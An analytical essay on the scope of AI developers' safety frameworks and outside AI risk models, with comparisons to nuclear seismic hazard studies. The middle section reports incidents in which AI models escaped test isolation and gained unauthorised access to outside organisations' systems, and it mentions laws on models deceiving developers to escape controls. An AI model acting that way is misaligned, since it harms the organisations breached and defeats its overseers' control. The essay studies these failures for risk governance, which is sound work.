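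OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to match its rivals if they all have strong safeguards, and to delay its models if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

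These clauses make sense if one company's restraint achieves nothing while others continue. But they let the least careful developer influence everyone's requirements. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not undercut each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. Both could still reduce their safeguards to just above the level of a third company that had none, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk. That judgment is easier to reach when the third company has already raised the baseline risk.

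*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company would not keep.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves a subtler choice of baseline. The threshold is met if a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so a measure of progress that normally multiplies by 9 in a year would multiply by 81.

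Suppose AI tools keep research at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half. The tools have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, reasoning that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and that a steady pace might just continue. This reasoning is coherent, but it also means that a model could do half of all AI research without crossing the threshold. Some of Anthropic's other obligations depend on crossing it, including its main requirement for outside review.

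### Who checks the scenarios

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models, which describe how each harm could come about. The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, outsiders may test how capable the model is or try to defeat its safeguards. They mostly check parameters, in the terms used for reactors. OpenAI takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government on what to track, but it chooses when to ask and what to do with the advice.

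The staff who do this work at OpenAI may have changed in 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts write the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether it is adequate. The report must explain how the company chose its threat models. A full outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, though since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand one.

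The reviewers are first asked whether the report gives enough information to assess "the identified risks". They may publish other concerns, including risks the report omits, but they are working from a list that someone else drew up. The mechanics in the car experiment were in a similar position, and they made only about half the necessary correction for what their list left out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Analysts usually assume completeness without saying so, and stating it as a claim lets reviewers challenge it. The report also has a section on considerations outside its scope and a review by Claude. That review can hardly count as an independent check, because Claude is the model family under assessment.

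Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". A commentary on the latest version of its safety framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone else.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each framework provides for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any systematic search for unknown risks, the step most likely to find a pathway to harm that the developer has missed.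 Most developers also did not quantify how much risk they would accept.

A developer that matched the best framework on each criterion would still have scored only 52%, so on many criteria no developer did well. This could be because the field is young or because all the developers share an interest in lighter requirements, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. The scores also measure what a company has written down, which may be more or less than what it does. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded. The graders also have an interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, develops risk modelling methods and would naturally favour criteria that reward those methods.

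### Harm that begins in a test

Developers also set the scope of an assessment by choosing the stage at which it begins. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployments, which include model releases and significant internal use. It requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the highest level, Critical, although OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through training if it expects a severe risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover released models, as well as internal models that the company considers significantly more dangerous than their predecessors because of misalignment or automated research. iTnews reported that Google DeepMind had widened its oversight of internal use in 2025, and the company says it looks for dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle".

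In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts it was assembling to share with METR. Its first search had missed those transcripts. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

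OpenAI's framework came close to covering risks that arise during testing. It noted that a model with advanced hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past the company's isolation and monitoring. But for models at the High level, one below Critical, it required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include tests. It also directed evaluators to use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, to see its full ability. The model is therefore less restrained during a test than it would be after release.

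OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

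Besides the problem of scope, staff misjudged the evidence they had. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

As written, Anthropic's policy covered less. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its category for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards for the evaluation. Google DeepMind did have a threshold for cyberattacks, but committing to detect a dangerous ability during testing does not by itself mean treating the test as a possible source of harm.

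Defenders of the frameworks can fairly reply that nobody died and that the damage was far below what any of them calls severe or catastrophic. They would leave break-ins during tests to ordinary computer security. But a more capable model could do far more harm in the same way, and these break-ins begin before any of the safeguards on a released product apply. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, and now states that the danger of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework. Anthropic's August report has sections on monitoring and isolating models during training and evaluations.

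Lawmakers have drawn similar boundaries. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report certain dangerous events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but the draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. SB 53 has a narrower exception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. These exceptions are sensible in that a company that had to report every alarming test result might run fewer tests. But the people who drafted them evidently assumed, as the developers did,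 that researchers can observe danger safely in a test. These legislators had no AI product to sell, which suggests that the assumption does not depend on a commercial interest.

### Weighing the motives

A wider scope costs developers money and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and it paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. These costs give a company a reason to leave test runs out, but they also give an honest company with limited resources a reason to monitor the riskiest work first, which is how OpenAI explains its earlier choice. OpenAI closed the gap after the incident, but as with earlier accidents, the fix is weak evidence of why the gap existed.

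A change that Anthropic made in 2025 fits a commercial motive better. Its ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of attacker a company should be able to stop from stealing a model. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees acting alone. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were those working for the most capable states. The change made the standard easier to meet. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

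Anthropic published the change and gave two reasons for it. The biological danger it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through people bypassing the safeguards than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. Both reasons are plausible and unrelated to the release date. The timing is suspicious, but a company is also likely to examine a standard's requirements closely when it prepares to apply them for the first time.

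Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, an AI developer may also gain from making its product look dangerous. A model that can break into well-defended systems is clearly capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. When OpenAI gave its Astra model the first Critical rating for hacking, it both announced a risk and advertised an ability. However, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to its most advanced hacking skills, which suggests that publicity was not its only motive.

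A framework about engineered pandemics and self-improving AI can serve both commercial motives, because it makes the technology look powerful and leaves out harms that today's products may already be causing, such as emotional dependence. But a framework meant for catastrophes would have this scope whatever the developer's motives, and OpenAI and Anthropic both address everyday harms in other documents.

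Whether a danger can be measured explains some of the choices better than commercial interest does. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can be measured, and Google DeepMind added manipulation after doing research on it. Commercial interest alone probably does not determine the lists, because the three companies sell similar products but leave out different dangers. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks but not manipulation, Google DeepMind tracks both, and Anthropic has a threshold for neither. Anthropic also went beyond its own rules in February 2026, when it published a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 despite having concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that required one.

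The three companies differ much less in who makes the final decision. In each, the company's own staff choose the threat models, and outsiders normally become involved when the company chooses to include them or the law requires it. One would expect this arrangement from companies that wanted to keep control of the scope, but it is also the easiest to set up in a field with few experienced outside reviewers.

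Frameworks also leave room for biased results. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, so the number of attempts allowed can determine whether a measured capability crosses a threshold. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated research had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A developer in that position can reach a favorable result without removing a danger from the list it assesses, because its own judgment decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

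## AI risk models by advocates, critics and outside groups

AI companies build models of AI risk, but so do researchers at charities and universities, and people who think the danger is exaggerated. Most of these other groups don't sell AI, but they may have a mission, a funder or a well-known prediction to defend. If they influenced results mainly through model structure, those who want AI development to slow down would probably leave safeguards out of their models, and sceptics would probably add obstacles.

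### Chains of premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for worrying about AI into six premises. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on reducing risks from AI. The argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones were.

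| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
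| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but kept the same premises.

Some critics, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that multiplying so many steps makes the result too low. The institute works to prevent this kind of catastrophe, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each hurdle made his chance of winning about 2%, but he won. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably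 stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People are also reluctant to give any single step a 95% probability, and a list of hurdles can leave out ways around them.

But the number of steps is not evidence of bias, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives a correct result however many there are. To show that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is too low, a critic has to identify a premise that deserves a higher probability given the earlier ones, or describe a route to the same catastrophe that does not depend on every premise. For example, a small group deliberately using AI to seize power would not depend on the third premise, although Carlsmith was estimating only the risk from unintended power-seeking.

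The opposite objection is that the premises make the result too high because they follow a single path to disaster. They lead readers to think about how each step could happen, but include no separate steps for the many ways people might notice and correct the problem. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues that Carlsmith gave too little support for the claim that capable systems would seek power on this scale. Critics who think the result is too high have to identify a necessary step towards catastrophe that the six probabilities don't already account for. If they propose that governments would step in after the first serious accident, Carlsmith can reply that this possibility is one reason he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

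Soares and Thorstad both reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy, which asked reviewers for their own probabilities. Soares put the overall risk above 77% and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. Because all the reviewers were given the same six premises, this gap is strong evidence that the probabilities assigned to the premises can matter more than the argument's structure. However, a single probability can reflect many beliefs about what would happen. Someone who gives the fifth premise 1% may be picturing a dozen safeguards that the argument never lists.

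Sceptics also build estimates by multiplying a chain of probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten to get 0.4%. The ten included a 16% chance that AI would become cheap enough to run and a 70% chance that wars would not derail progress. Moving each probability halfway to 100% would raise the result to 12%. Sanders worked at OpenAI, which benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon, so his employer's interest probably doesn't explain such a low estimate.

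### The growth curve in AI 2027

Another of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the risk at 65%. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The group also has a public position on AI development, which is that superintelligence should be delayed until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The group became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a story about AI systems that automate AI research and then rapidly surpass humans. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a model to forecast when AI would become better at coding than the best human engineers. In one version, they extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete about half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person to complete. They assumed in some simulations that the horizon would keep doubling at a constant pace,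 and in others that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

That second assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. All the later doublings put together then take a limited amount of time, however many there are:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

AI's time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long AI would take, from three starting points, to reach tasks that need 2,000 hours of human work, or about a working year.

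| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| One minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| One second | 114 months | 45 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour delays the result by almost five years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than a year if each doubling is faster than the last. In the second case, evidence about what AI can do today, which should be the best-measured part of the forecast, hardly affects the result.

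A physicist who blogs as titotal made this criticism in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025) and added that the accelerating curve had little justification and fitted past data poorly. Titotal had criticised predictions of AI catastrophe before, so the critic also had a public position to defend, but readers can check the mathematics regardless of who wrote it.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve on the grounds that an AI system that can do everything an expert can do has no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon cannot keep doubling at a constant pace forever. This is a good argument for some acceleration at some point, but it does not establish when the acceleration begins or whether each doubling should take 10% or 3% less time than the last.

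In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that forecast the full automation of coding several years later than before. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. A group that wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to publish this change.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast was a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the group's forecasters now think a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless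 somebody deliberately slows development.

The group's model had therefore underestimated the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its members built it to exaggerate that pace. METR's estimate also makes titotal's alternative, steady growth, look less plausible than it did in 2025, although it doesn't confirm the particular curve that titotal criticized. However, the update combines a forecast with a campaign by calling for an urgent pause. Lifland and colleagues also note that they published it quickly and may have made errors.

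The group also used several methods, which gave different dates. Keeping only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027 for the automation of research. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 made the date later. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group published all of these results, so readers could see how much the date depended on the method.

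An outsider's version of the AI Futures Project's model makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of structure from the effect of a single number. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) makes AI progress depend on an extra skill, judging whether a result that looks good on a test is valuable in practice. AI may learn this skill more slowly than the others because it is harder to measure. If AI improves at it as fast as at the others, the model's date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is June 2027, compared with July 2027 in the AI Futures Project's forecast. If AI improves at it a sixth as fast, the date becomes February 2029. Adding the skill changed the date by only a month. The long delay came from assuming slower improvement, which the model could not include without the added skill.

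### How much a six-week delay delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The next day the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

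The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If nothing could move forward without the new model, a 42-day delay would set progress towards dangerous capabilities back by 42 days. If that progress continued at 94% of its normal speed, the setback would be about two and a half days. The result therefore depends heavily on how much future progress relies on this training run rather than on the researchers' other work in the meantime. Lifland thinks the risk model slightly underestimates the setback.

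The estimate counts only one effect, the change in when dangerous capabilities arrive. It leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which Amodei said were for improving security and alignment. If the company used them to make its models much harder to steal, the figure would not include that benefit. It also excludes any influence on other companies or on governments. Lifland evidently thinks such effects matter, because he argues in the same post that a broader pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. These omissions make the delay look less useful than it may be.

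Lifland disclosed this limit by introducing the figure as being "from a capabilities delay perspective", though a number like "two to three days" is easy to repeat without that phrase. The small figure also suits the post's argument, summed up in its subtitle, that Anthropic's plans do not go far enough. But a group that supports pauses could equally want a large figure, to show that pauses work, so its mission doesn't clearly predict which way it would lean.

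The post is more favourable to another of Anthropic's plans, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. The wait has more effect than the longer training delay because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model and found that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Because Gould and Bostock used the same model, their calculation helps confirm the group's arithmetic but not the model itself.

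### From attack scenarios to dollars

The most detailed risk models from outside the companies cover cyberattacks by criminals and states that use AI. Most of the researchers who built them are at SaferAI, which graded the developers' safety frameworks. Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method.

1. Choose a small set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
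3. Estimate those quantities for a baseline world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability, called benchmarks, that are relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty, into a yearly total.

In each scenario, the total comes from four quantities:

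yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $100,000 of damage when they succeed. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the harm rises about fivefold, to $51 million. Multiplying several modest estimates can therefore produce a large total, even if the model omits no scenarios.

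*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine. But the modellers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so they were likely to find increases in most of them. The result therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all kinds of cyberattack AI makes worse.

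Another selection rule, a preference for attacks that were already common, has the opposite effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it could leave out new combinations, such as AI agents attacking self-driving cars, but they think such attacks will make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. The method also works poorly for anything that has never happened. No percentage increase can raise a baseline of zero attackers, so the modellers have to invent a number.

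In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise AI developers for concentrating on spectacular new attacks when AI may do more damage by improving ordinary ones. Modellers could defend studying only familiar attacks or only unprecedented ones, but the two choices would probably produce very different risk totals.

### Independent steps and defenders who stand still

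In these models, an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step the modellers include. Treating the steps as independent can make success look much too rare. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed 90% of the time at each step and the others 50%, so the average for each step is 70%. Multiplying the five averages gives a 17% chance of success. The correct figure is 31%, because skilled attackers complete the whole attack 59% of the time and the others 3%.

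SaferAI avoids part of this problem by modelling each class of attacker separately and asking experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. Its models do not measure the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful, in which case 200 attackers each succeed 20% of the time, or not very useful, in which case 100 attackers each succeed 10% of the time. The average number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of attackers (150) by the average success rate (15%) gives only 22.5.

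Assuming independence has the opposite effect, raising the estimate, when an attacker has a choice of routes. If two routes each work half the time and fail for unrelated reasons, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time. If the same defence blocks both, the second route adds nothing and the figure is 50%. A critic therefore can't tell whether a model that assumes independence gives too high or too low an estimate without looking at how its steps combine.

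The models also include improvements by attackers but not by defenders. If AI doubled attackers' success rate from 5% to 10%, but new defences stopped half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the rate would return to 5%. The modellers justify the omission with research suggesting that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, because determined people can still get round developers' safeguards. Both assumptions may be reasonable for the next few months, but they raise the risk estimate, and the error would grow if defenders caught up or safeguards improved.

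| Choice in the SaferAI models | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Keep only scenarios in which AI should help attackers | Raises the average increase due to AI |
| Prefer attacks that are already common | Lowers total risk by leaving out new kinds of attack |
| Require every included step to succeed, with no allowance for unlisted routes | Lowers the chance of success |
| Ignore the link between success rates and the number of attackers | Lowers expected harm |
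| Hold defences fixed | Raises the increase due to AI |
| Assume attackers get past developers' safeguards | Raises the increase due to AI |
| Leave rare, extremely costly attacks without a separate model | Lowers expected harm |

Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so whether they cancel out is unknown. The modellers' stake in the result does not explain them well, since some raise the risk estimates and others lower them, and the modellers disclose nearly all of them. SaferAI's interest in promoting risk modelling could encourage it to overstate its method's reliability, but its team advises readers not to base decisions on the exact figures.

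### When the same model gives different answers

The SaferAI team also compared results from different estimators using the same risk model. Its nine human experts worked only on ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds for all nine scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger.

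The model's structure cannot explain that gap, because both groups filled in the same model. A stake in the result doesn't seem to explain it either. But the totals for eight of the nine scenarios come only from the simulated experts, so those totals may all be too low.

The way in which the team combined ranges may also have affected the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the risk, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated an average from each expert's range:

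average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the best guess for baseline damage is $10 million, with a range of $2 million to $90 million and an average of $22 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess for a world with AI but gives a range of $5 million to $15 million, the average falls to $10 million, and AI seems to have more than halved the damage. The simulated experts did tend to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and the team thinks this contributed to the apparent falls. The simulated experts also expected AI tools to hinder such sophisticated attackers.

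### Drawing the network

The SaferAI models are simple examples of Bayesian networks, which Jackson and colleagues propose as a better basis for deciding when an AI model has become too dangerous. A Bayesian network represents each variable, such as the attacker's skill or the quality of a fraudulent message, as a node. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. Drawing an arrow from the attacker's skill to each of the five steps in the earlier example would give the correct answer of 31% instead of 17%.

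A modeller still has to think of including skill as a variable. Jackson and colleagues describe choosing the nodes and arrows as a separate stage from putting numbers on them, and modellers can use data or expert advice for both. They recommend connecting each variable to several scenarios so that the model doesn't depend on one perfect scenario. They apply the approach to phishing, and their analysis includes defences that use AI, one of the things missing from the SaferAI models.

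The number of probabilities a modeller needs grows quickly with each added arrow. To describe a node with two possible states, the modeller needs 32 probabilities if five other two-state nodes affect it, and 1,024 if ten do. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues lists the calculations and the number of parameters as limits on how far these networks can grow. Modellers therefore have an honest reason to leave arrows out, and an interested party could give the same reason.

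Interested parties can also influence a risk estimate through the numbers they supply. When data are scarce, a model can count an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, depending on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks that a kind of fraudulent message fools 20% of people, and a trial then finds that it fools 25 out of 50. If the opinion counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is 45%. If it counts as 100, the estimate is 30%. An expert employed by a company could keep the estimate low just by claiming to be very sure.

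A Bayesian network is designed to update its probabilities, so new evidence can correct that estimate over time, but updating does not add a node that the modeller left out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that attempts to quantify AI risk have followed what researchers can measure more than what matters most. The SaferAI team, for example, found no suitable benchmark for the skill of deceiving people, so it used tests of technical hacking to estimate AI's effect on fraud that relies on deception.

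## Ways of checking a model's scope and structure

Earthquake analysts, bank regulators and nuclear engineers have developed ways of checking what a risk model contains, and AI researchers are starting to use them. Some of these methods only prompt experts to consider hazards they may have forgotten, while others take choices away from the party with a stake in the result.

### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

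In the 1980s, two groups estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute worked for the electricity industry. Both covered the same 56 sites. According to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher for the rare, strong shaking that usually contributes most to the risk of a reactor accident.

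Livermore sent experts written questionnaires, kept their answers anonymous and held no workshops, while EPRI gave teams of earth scientists a shared database and brought them together. When analysts ran both groups' computer programs on the same inputs, the results were similar, so the difference between the groups' original results came from the inputs.

An important cause was a missing link between two of those inputs. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the equation

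log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a sets the overall number, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. Suppose an area has had one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. That record fits a = 2.2 with b = 0.8, and also a = 3.8 with b = 1.2. The first pair implies an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more about every 400 years, and the second about every 2,500 years. An analyst who treats a and b as unrelated will also combine 3.8 with 0.8, which implies one every ten years, along with four of magnitude 4 or more every year. Averaging all four combinations makes strong earthquakes about 18 times as frequent as averaging the two that fit the record. The analyst has not changed any value of a or b, only ignored the connection between them.

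The other main cause was one of the five experts who had estimated how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance from an earthquake. This expert's answers were far outside the range of the other four. If four experts put the frequency of dangerous shaking at once in 10,000 years and a fifth puts it at once in 500, the average is almost five times the four experts' estimate. A standard from the US Department of Energy, DOE (1992), plotted Livermore's results for the Savannah River nuclear site with and without this expert. It also included preliminary new results that were about eight times lower at one level of shaking.

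The industry's estimates were lower, as one might expect if interests had influenced them. But the causes the NRC identified could have operated without anyone favouring a client, and the NRC notes that experts also disagreed significantly within each study. Two studies are too few to rule out that interests influenced the estimates.

### Proponents and evaluators

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI paid for a committee of seven to recommend a better method. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, began work in 1993 and reported in 1997. It designed a procedure that separates the people who argue for a model from the people who decide how much weight each model deserves. It did not decide which of the two studies was right.

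| Role | Task | Influence on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data or methods without interpreting what they mean for the risk | Information only |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model | Argument only |
| Evaluator | Questions the others, selects or builds models and gives each a weight | Shares responsibility for the result |
| Peer reviewer | Checks that the evaluators considered the full range of models and justified their choices | Can withhold approval |

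The more demanding versions of the procedure, Levels 3 and 4, involve at least three workshops. At the first, participants identify the most important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents of rival models debate the models in front of the evaluators. The evaluators then build a logic tree, a diagram whose branches are alternative models with weights that add up to 1. At the third workshop, the evaluators see how each branch affects the result and defend their choices. One person may play two roles at different times, and a study of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site in Nevada issued hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to keep the roles distinct.

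The final estimate is usually a weighted average:

average frequency = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where h is the frequency of dangerous shaking according to one model and w is that model's weight. Suppose a plant's owner favours a model in which a nearby fault is inactive, and a rival model in which it is active gives a frequency ten times higher. Giving the rival model a weight of 20% raises the estimate to 2.8 times the owner's figure. The evaluators can still leave the rival out, but they have to explain why in writing, and the peer reviewers check the explanation.

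An owner who cannot exclude the rival model can still argue for giving it a small weight. A 2% weight raises the estimate by only 18%. The NRC tells peer reviewers to judge the reasons for the weights rather than the weights in detail. At Level 4, the person who combines the experts' assessments may give one expert's assessment little or no weight. This rule is meant for an expert who refuses to evaluate other people's models fairly, but it could also be used against a dissenter who is right.

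The best evidence that the procedure can withstand a sponsor's influence comes from PEGASOS, a Level 4 study paid for by the owners of four Swiss nuclear plants. The Swiss regulator hired the peer reviewers, who reported to it and not to the project. The study estimated a higher earthquake hazard than studies from about fifteen years earlier. The organisation managing the project attributed most of the increase to a calculation error in the earlier studies and their poor treatment of how much shaking varies between earthquakes. The sponsor blamed the procedure for an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties" and later paid for a refinement using new data. Other specialists rejected the complaint, but the case does not show that the higher estimate was accurate.

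The NRC expects any suitable group of evaluators to reach essentially the same answer. Testing this would require two separate groups to study the same site. The NRC's confidence partly reflects the views of people who had run such studies and helped write the guidance.

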